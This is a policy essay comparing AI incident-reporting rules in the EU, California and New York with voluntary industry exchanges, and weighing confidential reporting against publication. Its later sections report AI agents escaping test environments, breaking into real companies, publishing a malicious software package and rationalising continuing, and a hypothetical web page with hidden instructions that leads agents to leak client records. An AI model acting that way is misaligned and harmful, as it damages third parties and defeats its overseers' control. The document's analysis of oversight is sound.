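The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models and another for providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

For general-purpose models, Article 55 requires developers to report "relevant information about serious incidents" without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). The Act presumes that a model is covered if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*), and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

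A code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 sets specific deadlines for "without undue delay". Signing it is optional, and developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The incident section of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* bases the deadline for the first report on the kind of harm.

| What the incident led to | First report due within |
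|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

Each reporting period starts when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model played a part. The limits of 2, 10 and 15 days match the Act's limits for high-risk systems, but the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches comes from the code.

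That class covers two different events. Under the code's definition, weights have been "exfiltrated" if either an unauthorised person or the model itself takes them out of secure storage. A developer that finds a copy of its newest model on an outside server therefore has five days to report it, whether or not it knows who or what moved the file. With separate channels, the developer would first have to decide whether the event was a theft or an accident.

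The first report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the developer's response. The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. By then it must explain the root cause, including the inputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. After an attack, that explanation contains much the same information as the steps for reproducing the incident, which a careful person would leave blank on the OECD's form. A developer has less reason to leave it out of a report that only officials will read.

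The rule on stolen weights has a weaker legal basis than the rest. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists death, harm to health, disruption of infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and harm to property or the environment, but not theft of a model. Recital 115, in the Act's explanatory preamble, discusses incident reporting and then mentions "model theft" as something developers should guard against. The clearest duty to report a theft that has hurt nobody is in the code, which developers are free not to sign. A developer that had not signed could argue that Article 55 does not oblige it to report such a theft, though the Commission might well disagree.

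The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened within 15 days. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities. National authorities must immediately tell the Commission about every serious incident.

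Article 73 has formally applied since August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments postponing the main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028 are now in force. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Section 1 contains the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, so until those rules apply, a provider could reasonably question whether it has a high-risk system to report on.

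Article 78 governs what officials may do with the reports. The text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires everyone who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, and in particular to protect trade secrets and source code. The European Commission's *Recital 167* adds national security, criminal proceedings and classified information. The same protections apply whether the information comes from an accident or an attack. Article 78 seems to let officials publish a summary without the sensitive parts, but neither the code nor Article 73 requires anyone to write one.

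### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as any of four things:

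- unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

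A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

The law calls all of these safety incidents, although the first would be a security incident in nuclear usage, so a developer doesn't have to classify an event as an accident or an attack. Most events count only once somebody has been hurt, and the exception is hard to explain. A developer may have to report a model that deceives its monitors even if it has harmed no one. But if a thief copies the same model and can run it with no monitors at all, the developer need not report the theft until it leads to death, injury or catastrophic damage.

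The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public may also report incidents. Developers' reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot use that law to obtain them. The Office of Emergency Services or the state's attorney general may pass these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security.

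The public will get an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information". The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day, so its reporting duty is not yet in force. It copies California's definition almost word for word but sets a much shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it knows enough to reasonably believe so, which means a company cannot gain time by delaying its determination. Reports go to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million,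 and up to $3 million for each later violation.

New York also exempts the reports from its freedom of information law and will publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2028. But its AI law lets the office consider further publication requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident, so New York could make its system more open without new legislation.

Both states have prepared for a federal reporting rule. If California accepts a federal rule as equivalent to its own, a developer can comply with the federal rule instead, even if that rule doesn't require reporting to California. New York would still require a copy of the report.

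### The rules compared

The table shows the position in December 2026.

| | EU: Article 55 and the code | EU: Article 73 | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force; the code is optional | Formally applies, but most high-risk rules start in December 2027 or later | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| **Who reports** | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
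| **Recipient** | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Usually the authority of the country where the incident happened | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| **Deadline** | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
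| **Theft of weights** | 5 days under the code | No specific rule | Only if death, injury or catastrophic harm results | Only if death, injury or catastrophic harm results |
| **What the public must get** | No incident report or summary | No incident report or summary | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 |

The differences matter in the invented theft from the previous section, in which an engineer noticed on 1 June that somebody had copied a new model's weights. If the developer has signed the EU code and all these laws are in force, it must report the theft to the AI Office by 6 June. It does not have to tell California or New York, even after the frauds in October, unless somebody was injured or the losses were enormous, so those two governments might never hear of the theft through their own reporting systems.

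Even in the EU, the updates may stop while the thief still has the model. The code treats an incident as resolved once the developer has put the harm right "if possible" and taken steps to assess and reduce the remaining risk. That is sensible for a report on a faulty product, but the danger from stolen weights continues after the developer's repairs, and officials would need another way to track it.

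The EU code and California's law would also differ on the incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. The EU code puts a serious breach of this kind in the five-day class, whatever the developer intended. California's definition probably would not cover it, since nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. In California, the developer would have to report it only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

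### SAFE, a voluntary exchange

Companies have proposed their own system, which would cover many of the events these laws miss. On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, published the Open Secure AI Alliance's draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Alliance members NVIDIA, Cisco, Red Hat, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face contributed to the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The alliance has more than 120 member organisations.

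SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. The name suggests attacks, but the foundation's announcement also mentions AI systems that fail in unexpected ways. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that intent does not decide whether an event is reportable. A member would take these steps:

1. **Keep the evidence.** The draft lists nine categories, including the instructions an agent received, the tools it used, its permissions and any human approvals, according to TinyFish (2026), a technology company.
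2. **Tell those affected.** Customers should hear of a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours.
3. **Report in confidence.** The exchange should have a report within four business days.
4. **Publish a preliminary report.** This is due within 30 days, subject to security, legal and similar limits.

Cybersecurity Dive reported the deadlines. The exchange would then compare incidents, look for safeguards that keep failing, and publish recommendations. The Linux Foundation says the recommendations could include tests and detection rules that other organisations can use directly.

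Suppose a payroll company discovers on a Monday that its AI agent has sent employees' bank details to a stranger. If the reporting deadlines run from discovery, the company must tell its customers by Thursday and the exchange by Friday, and a preliminary public report follows about a month later. The company does not need to know by Friday whether the stranger planted instructions for the agent or the agent picked the wrong address.

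As drafted, SAFE is more open than the government systems. None of the reporting rules above requires a developer to notify affected customers or publish anything about a particular incident, though other laws, such as data protection laws, may do so. But SAFE would apply only to organisations that choose to take part, and in August 2026 it was still a draft for comment.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

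In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* says that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the first stage.

The forum's member companies share information on weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, on threats from people trying to get at the models, and on "capabilities of concern", which include help with weapons, cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security, such as improving their defences or testing their own models, and not to make a competing product better in other ways. The forum reports that the exchange has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it gives no examples, so outsiders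 cannot judge how much it has achieved.

This agreement doesn't separate accidents from attacks either. A jailbreak exposes the same weakness whether a customer discovers it by chance or a criminal uses it. But the forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reporting. It argues that companies would tell their competitors less about a weakness if doing so triggered a legal duty to report it. It would use compulsory reports for serious incidents that meet a clear definition, and voluntary exchanges for near misses and early warnings.

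That would split reports by severity, and both kinds would normally stay out of public view. The government would also not hear about many near misses. The forum's members would benefit, because they are the companies that would otherwise have to report. Still, the forum's worry about very broad reporting duties is reasonable, because an authority that receives a report of every odd output may overlook a serious incident.

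### Why send everything to one place

The best reason for a single confidential report is that the person filing it often doesn't know whether the event was an accident or an attack. With separate channels, a wrong guess can send a report to people who lack the knowledge or authority to act on it, and may put details of an attack on a public register. With one confidential channel, the developer reports what happened and leaves the classification for later. The ITDB gets the same benefit by applying one set of access rules to all its incidents.

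A single recipient can also see patterns that separate recipients would miss. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) describes incident reporting as an early warning that lets authorities identify harmful patterns.

Separate reporting could make it harder to notice that several incidents share a cause. Suppose someone hides instructions for AI agents in a popular web page about tax rules. An accountant's agent reads the page and emails a client's records to a stranger, and the agent's supplier reports an accident. A bank catches its own agent trying to do the same, finds the hidden text and reports an attack. A third company notices only that its agent has asked for permissions it does not need, and reports a near miss. If accidents go to one office and attacks to another, it may be some time before anyone notices that all three agents had read the same page.

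Nuclear authorities already use a single restricted portal, USIE, for emergencies of any cause. It is a good precedent for fast reporting, but it connects governments, whereas a reporting system for AI would depend on companies to report against their own interests.

Existing laws deliver only part of the benefit. The Commission should eventually be well placed to compare cases, because its AI Office receives reports on general-purpose models and national authorities must pass on incidents with high-risk systems. Reports in California and New York go to separate state offices, which may share them with other agencies, but no rule requires anyone to compare the two sets. More importantly, both states define incidents so narrowly that companies would not have to report any of the three events in the example. The states might therefore never receive the reports they would need to find a pattern.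 SAFE would do better if all three companies were members and reported honestly.

A single office can ask different people different questions, so it could still collect what security specialists need, though McGregor and Grosse might object that a general incident office will not ask for it. Their preferred remedy, a common form with an extension for attacks, would work just as well if every form went to the same office. Reports under the EU code are already meant to include the inputs that led to an incident and any safeguards that somebody bypassed. The remaining dispute is over who should read the report first and how much the public should see.

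A single report can also have several readers. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) describe FLARE-AI, a tool that lets anyone report a flaw or incident once and sends the report to everyone who needs to see it. They built it because reports of flaws that affect many AI systems often reach only one company. At its launch in July 2026 it was a demonstration that delivered reports to a few organisations, so it shows that the design is possible but not yet that it works at scale.

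In practice, whoever first receives the report needs enough skilled staff to tell a harmless fault from the start of an attack. The forum also rightly points out that a duty to report does not create the capacity to respond. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter were worried about this in 2025, and supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team that implements the Act to 200.

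The other difficulty is that a complete collection of reports would be worth stealing. The AI Office could hold descriptions of how attackers had defeated the safeguards of every leading model. Splitting the reports between two offices would limit what a thief could get from either one. A single office could get similar protection by keeping the technical details apart from the basic facts, as the ITDB does with the two parts of its form.

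### How little the public would learn

An obvious objection is that people outside government and industry would learn very little from these systems. California's summary will combine incidents and leave out names, much like the ITDB's published totals, and will probably be even less informative. The ITDB has thousands of incidents, enough to show that thefts often happen during transport. Few companies train models large enough to fall under California's law, and few events will meet its definition of an incident, so there may be no trend to describe.

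Anonymity is also difficult with so few companies. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter assumed that its rules would apply to about 5 to 15 developers. If a summary mentions an AI agent that lost control of a warehouse robot and injured a worker, anyone who follows the news may guess whose agent it was. To hide the company's identity, officials would have to remove the robot, the warehouse or both, and readers would then learn only that an AI system had injured someone.

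Defenders of confidential reporting can answer that only the report is secret. California's exemption prevents people from obtaining it through the state's public records law, but does not stop the developer from announcing the incident or the police from warning those in danger. The 24-hour rule exists to quickly inform an authority that can protect people. The EU code also asks developers to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and risk assessments where necessary to deal with systemic risks, so incident reports are not the public's only source of information.

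This answer works well for emergencies but much less well for everything else. It leaves the decision to publish with the developer, which may want to avoid embarrassment, or with officials who have no duty to publish. The code's risk assessments describe what a developer expected its model to do, and readers need to know about the incidents to judge whether the developer was right. Justin Flores, commenting on an article about SAFE in August 2026, complained that the public knew nothing about that summer's escapes by AI agents until the developers chose to disclose them.

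A confidential report can coexist with a prompt public one. USIE feeds the public NEWS page, while the technical documents stay restricted. The EU and the two states have set up confidential reporting but have no equivalent of NEWS. New York's office comes closest because it has the authority to consider requiring more publication.

### Whose interests an industry exchange would serve

A further problem with SAFE is that the companies that have the incidents would also run the exchange. Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations development official, accepts in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that companies need somewhere to admit failures without immediately facing a lawsuit. But he objects that the draft includes governments and standards bodies only as "non-controlling observers" and gives no role to any international public institution.

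Accascina thinks that matters because the exchange would influence what counts as an AI incident and which lessons come out of it. Members would choose categories that suit their own businesses. He compares this with the management of internet names and addresses, which the United States began to hand over to a private body in 1998. He argues that the body worked well technically but took until 2016 to gain the international legitimacy it could have had from the beginning.

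TinyFish makes a related criticism. Aviation's confidential reporting system sends pilots' reports to NASA, which neither regulates airlines nor competes with them, but SAFE's reports would go to the alliance itself. A company might then have to explain its worst failure to an organisation that includes its competitors and suppliers. The draft lists removing identifying details as a principle, but as of August 2026 nobody had put it into practice.

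The 30-day public report is also open to abuse. Its limits have good uses, such as keeping a weakness quiet until there is a fix, but they could let a company delay a report because its lawyers are nervous. Accascina asks whom publication has to be safe for: the company whose system failed, the users still at risk, or the researchers trying to understand the weakness.

The Linux Foundation has a partial reply. Its announcement says that no single company or part of the industry should control the findings, and the draft calls for independent governance that represents the whole field. The foundation also invited anyone to comment and propose changes. These commitments are sensible, but governance balanced among different kinds of company could still depend on companies. When Flores asked what SAFE could offer without the power to make anyone report, Accascina replied that a common record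 would be better than none. That is a fair reason to start the exchange, but not to rely on it instead of a legal duty to report.

Accascina would keep individual reports confidential but make the lessons public by default. Any exception would be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but someone else would make the final decision on whether publication was safe. He would also have public bodies such as the OECD help design the categories and distribute the lessons, without a veto or access to the confidential reports.

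His rule would fix much of what is wrong with SAFE, and governments could apply it to their own reports too. But lessons with the names removed would still poorly serve those who need to know which model was stolen, such as a bank preparing for fraud by that model.

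## The case for publishing AI thefts, misuse and attacks as well

A bank can prepare for fraud committed with a stolen AI model only if it knows about the theft. Supporters of wide publication would therefore make secrecy the exception, even for security incidents. A company or government would need a specific reason for each detail it withheld, beyond the fact that the event was an attack.

Public databases already list fraud and attacks involving AI alongside accidents, and the largest AI developers publish accounts of how people have misused their models.

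### Public databases of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database collects public accounts of harm and near-harm from AI systems. Anyone can submit an account, and editors decide whether to accept it and which incident it belongs to. Readers can often compare several accounts of the same event. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used 815 incidents from the database that had 3,805 reports between them.

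In November 2026 the front page listed a driverless bus that had hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan. It also listed a Taiwanese romance scam in which prosecutors said a gang had used voice cloning to defraud more than 20,000 people. The latest report came from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and described AI agents that had tried to exploit its website during another company's safety tests.

The database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, put 27 of them under scams and fraud, 25 under political influence operations and 12 under sexual imagery. These three groups are mostly deliberate misuse and make up 43% of the total. Another 18 incidents involved robotaxis and other machines in the physical world. Atherton warns that the numbers partly reflect what he chose to research, such as a run of cases from Kosovo, so they don't measure how common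 each kind of harm is.

The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, and the OECD does not independently verify the stories. By September 2026 the monitor had about 17,600 entries. In August it listed an attack that used AI-written code against industrial control systems alongside an American face-search service's accidental exposure of nine million facial images.

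These collections show that one public list can cover both accidents and attacks. They are much weaker evidence that companies could safely publish what they now keep secret, because the editors and the software mostly use information that is already public. According to an editor's note from the AI Incident Database (2026), the entries are always a fraction of what happens.

### What developers publish about misuse

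Developers can see misuse that no journalist has reported. Since early 2024, OpenAI has published threat reports on who misused its models and how, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). Google also publishes threat reports, including Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which draws on activity in its Gemini models, its own research, and its Mandiant unit's work for hacked organisations.

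Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is a detailed example. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud, weapons development and the unauthorised copying of its Claude models.

| Subject | What Anthropic published | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers** | A label for each group, its likely country or sponsor, and some online aliases | The names of most individuals |
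| **Victims** | The kind of organisation and roughly how much data the attackers reached | The names of most organisations |
| **Technical traces** | Internet addresses and domain names that defenders can search for | Signs specific to app stores, which it sent only to Apple and Google |
| **A network of fake dating apps** | The apps' names, and its scale: over 4,700 AI personas and at least 25,000 users in two weeks | How the apps' publishers identified themselves to the app stores |
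| **Copying of Claude** | The names of seven Chinese AI companies, and figures such as 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba | Most of the techniques |
| **Biological research** | Five cases, with an assessment of how much Claude had helped | Institutions, countries and research techniques |

Anthropic says it didn't identify the scientists in the biology cases because it doesn't claim they meant any harm and identifying them could put them in danger. It also says it withheld the specific biological agents, although it names the chikungunya virus in one case.

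The company also disclosed some of its own failures. Its safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the requests from a group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons. In one of the biology cases, an operator whose accounts the company had banned returned within days.

The report has two shortcomings for people outside the industry. Anthropic counted the dating apps' users over two weeks in April 2026, but the report didn't come out until September, five months later. It also doesn't name an airline where attackers reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, so passengers cannot tell from the report whether it was their airline. Anthropic says it contacted victims of that group, so the airline may have told its passengers separately.

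### Warnings for victims and other companies

Potential victims often need the details that a confidential report would keep from them. In a notice that the AI Incident Database listed in November 2026, the Medical Chamber of Slovenia warned that somebody had altered a video of a surgeon so that he seemed to recommend a supposed cure for parasites. The chamber named the surgeon and the product and repeated the false health claims, so a patient who had seen the advertisement could recognise it. If a government office had received the same facts in confidence, it would still have had to publish most of them to protect anyone.

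Other companies can also use the information. Anthropic describes a criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. A warning through the Frontier Model Forum's information exchange would have missed most of them, because only six companies have taken part in its first stage, whereas anyone can read a public report. But those thirty companies needed a fast private warning, since a public report months later would have come too late. Public reports are more useful to the attacker's next targets.

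### Checking what companies claim

Publication lets outsiders check and sometimes improve a company's account. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian activity in Africa. The project's researchers also independently confirmed who was involved. In another case, Microsoft had already published a report on a method that a Russian espionage group used, so readers can compare it with Anthropic's account.

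Independent checks matter because threat reports can serve the interests of the company that publishes them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One group produced posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The other was linked to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Both messages were bad for OpenAI, so it had a commercial reason to connect them with a foreign government. It published screenshots of the posts, so outsiders can look for the accounts, and it acknowledged that the posts attracted little attention. But outsiders cannot inspect the ChatGPT conversations on which it based much of its attribution.

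Outsiders have even less chance of checking that something did not happen. Google (2026) said in February that it had seen no direct attacks on leading AI models by advanced persistent threat groups, which are skilled, patient hackers who often work for governments. That may well be right, but companies choose what goes into these reports, so a reader cannot tell whether there were no attacks in those six months or the company left one out. If companies had a duty to publish attacks, a report that mentioned none would be stronger evidence that none had been seen.

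### How much attackers already know

Keeping an attack method secret achieves little if attackers already know it, and there is good evidence that they usually do. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers were adding AI to their existing routines rather than building new ones around it. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, noted that this had been the pattern since large language models appeared.

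Anthropic reached a similar conclusion a year later. None of the hacking operations in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique, but such operations now cost less because AI did work that used to require a team. Anthropic had picked its most notable and novel cases, so typical attacks probably use even more familiar techniques.

The argument does not apply to newly found flaws, which researchers usually keep private until the maker has had time to fix them. One group described in the same report found several previously unknown flaws in a security product, and a lone activist used an undocumented flaw in website software.

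### The intrusion that OpenAI kept quiet

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its AI. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024, citing two people familiar with the incident. The Star also ran the article, as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

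OpenAI's executives told staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 that an internal forum had been hacked, and they also informed the board, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). They did not tell the public for the next 15 months, and Fortune (2024) reported that they did not alert the FBI or other police.

Verdict, a technology news site, attributed the decision to the hacker having taken no information about customers or partners, and to the executives' belief that he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. *Hackers stole OpenAI secrets in a 2023 security breach* (Paganini, 2024) reported that the lack of stolen customer data was also why the police were not told.

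Neither reason concerns the usual dangers of publication. OpenAI did not say that an announcement would help other hackers, and it had not called the police, so there was no police investigation to protect. It had good reason not to warn customers, since no customer data had been taken, but other AI companies might have wanted to know that somebody was collecting design secrets from staff discussions. OpenAI may have been right that the hacker was acting alone, but the police had no chance to check.

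The intrusion prompted Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager at OpenAI, to write to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024 and denied that his security concerns were the reason. The disagreement mattered to governments and competitors, but they learned of it only because somebody talked to a newspaper.

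Still, it is hard to identify anyone an announcement in 2023 would have protected. The hacker took no model, and the press did not report any damage outside the company. The case is better evidence of how a company acts when disclosure is voluntary than of the harm secrecy causes.

Newer laws might not change the outcome. California would not require a report of the same intrusion today, because the hacker took no model weights and injured nobody. A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice might have to report it as a serious cybersecurity breach, but the AI Office would not have to publish the report.

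### Proposals for a government database

Several American proposals from 2024, now out of date, would have had the government collect reports of accidents and attacks together. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024), in *Message Incoming*, asked Congress to create a national AI Incident Reporting Hub. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published the proposal.

The hub would have accepted voluntary reports of failures, accidents and security breaches from companies, researchers, whistleblowers and the public. The form would have recorded whether an incident happened by itself or through intentional misuse, and would have required as little information as possible. Croxton and colleagues wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to run the hub, because NIST sets technical standards but does not punish companies. They estimated the cost at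 $10 million to $25 million a year.

The proposal treats openness as a way to build public trust and calls for the hub to share as much as possible, but the public would often have seen less detail than the government. Sensitive facts about AI systems would have stayed with government agencies, and people could have asked the hub to keep their names secret. Contributors might have received earlier or fuller access to the data if they shared at least a redacted version of their own reports.

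*Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, which Robusto wrote for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes much the same case. Robusto also co-wrote the earlier proposal, so the two documents aren't independent support.

The Secure AI Act, which Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced in May 2024, would have come closer to full publication. Robusto says it would have set up a public database of both safety and security incidents. That September a House committee approved the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which called only for a report on establishing a database. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Later state laws in California and New York kept individual reports confidential.

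Somebody also has to establish what happened in the incidents a database records. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, much like the boards that investigate transport accidents. It also recommended collecting compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports, and reports from the public and journalists. The agency could examine evidence that companies will not publish, such as the conversations behind OpenAI's attribution, and tell the public whether the evidence supports the company's account.

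### Whether publication teaches imitators

A detailed account of a successful attack can show others how to repeat it. Attackers seem to read such material. According to Anthropic, one hacker apparently collected submissions to bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, and used them to study particular targets.

AI also weakens the argument that attackers already know the methods. Professionals may know a technique that a beginner lacks the skill to apply. Anthropic now finds individuals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. If an AI model can fill the gaps in a beginner's knowledge, a fairly general description of an attack becomes more dangerous.

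One of Anthropic's own reports may have taught attackers a method. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI had carried out attacks with considerable autonomy. By September 2026, it had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated. The timing is consistent with imitation, but attackers could also download free tools that do much of the same work, and Anthropic does not suggest that any of them learned from its report. Many would probably have found the idea without it as models became better at acting on their own.

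The risk of publishing depends heavily on the subject. Scammers already know how a fake endorsement works, so a description mainly helps their potential victims. In biology, relatively few people have the relevant knowledge and the worst outcome is far more serious, so even a little help could matter. Anthropic's decision to publish the names of fake dating apps but withhold biological techniques therefore makes sense.

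### Publishing the fact before the method

A compromise is to publish the fact of an incident, its date and the known harm at once, and the method later or never. OpenAI could have announced in April 2023 that a hacker had copied discussions of its technology from a staff forum earlier that year, and that it had found no sign that he had reached customer data or the models. Press reports in 2024 disclosed roughly that much, and the information seems unlikely to have helped another hacker.

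Epoch AI's report on the agents that tried to exploit its website came close to this. Epoch published it in mid-November 2026, within about three weeks of the events. Epoch named the testing company, Trajectory Labs, but not the models or their developers, because it had not independently verified which ones were involved. A first notice can be incomplete, and leaving out an uncertain name is better than accusing the wrong company.

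The compromise needs some exceptions. A notice that would ruin a police operation should wait, but only for as long as the police can justify. In fraud cases, the authorities should immediately describe what a victim would see, because people can't protect themselves unless they know what the scam looks like. The description can leave out how the criminals produced it.

Other companies also need to learn the attack method quickly so that they can check their own systems for the same attack. If the public notice omits the method, a restricted report must go to those companies and to the makers of any flawed software. Supporters of full publication therefore still need a confidential channel, though they can insist that it hold only the dangerous details.

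Withholding the method also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a company has fixed the problem. Publishing the method a few months later would let them check the fix for an ordinary software flaw. If the method is a biological technique that should never become public, an independent investigator would have to check for them.

Somebody also has to decide when to release the method. Accascina's rule for SAFE, that someone other than the company has the final say, would suit this decision too. A default release date would help, which an outside body could postpone if the company showed that the details were still dangerous.

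## Whether an AI accident can be told from an attack

If accidents and attacks are reported through separate channels, someone has to classify each event when the first report arrives. This was hard in several 2026 cases where AI agents broke into other organisations' computers although nobody had told them to attack those organisations. What the developer saw as an accident was also an intrusion for the owner of the computers.

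### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an intruder got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials, according to Paubox, an email security company. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI models were responsible. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

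With separate channels, until somebody matched Hugging Face's report with OpenAI's, investigators would have been looking for a human culprit who did not exist.

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, Ross McKerchar called the case "more of a containment story than an attacker story". That fairly describes what OpenAI had to fix, but Hugging Face still had to deal with exposed credentials, as it would have after any other break-in.

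Casar, a US congressman who has written to OpenAI about the case, says that OpenAI's agents first got past the company's internet boundary on 26 May. He says that its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but that the company let the tests continue. An employee who sees such an alert may not know whether an outsider has broken in or an agent has got out, and a rule for sorting accidents from attacks would have to work at that point.

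### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases and found three. In each test, its Claude model had to find hidden information by breaking into a fictional organisation's computers. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests.

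- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for software written in Python. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
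- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped after working out that the target was real.

Anthropic identified the three incidents on 24 July, began notifying the owners on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The first two owners it reached had noticed nothing, so they could not have reported the incidents without Anthropic's search.

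The search missed a fourth case. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic found this in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. It disclosed the case in September 2026 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and said a wider search of about 481 million transcripts had found nothing else as severe.

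Anthropic also revised its explanation in the September document. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, partly because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning. Anthropic now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

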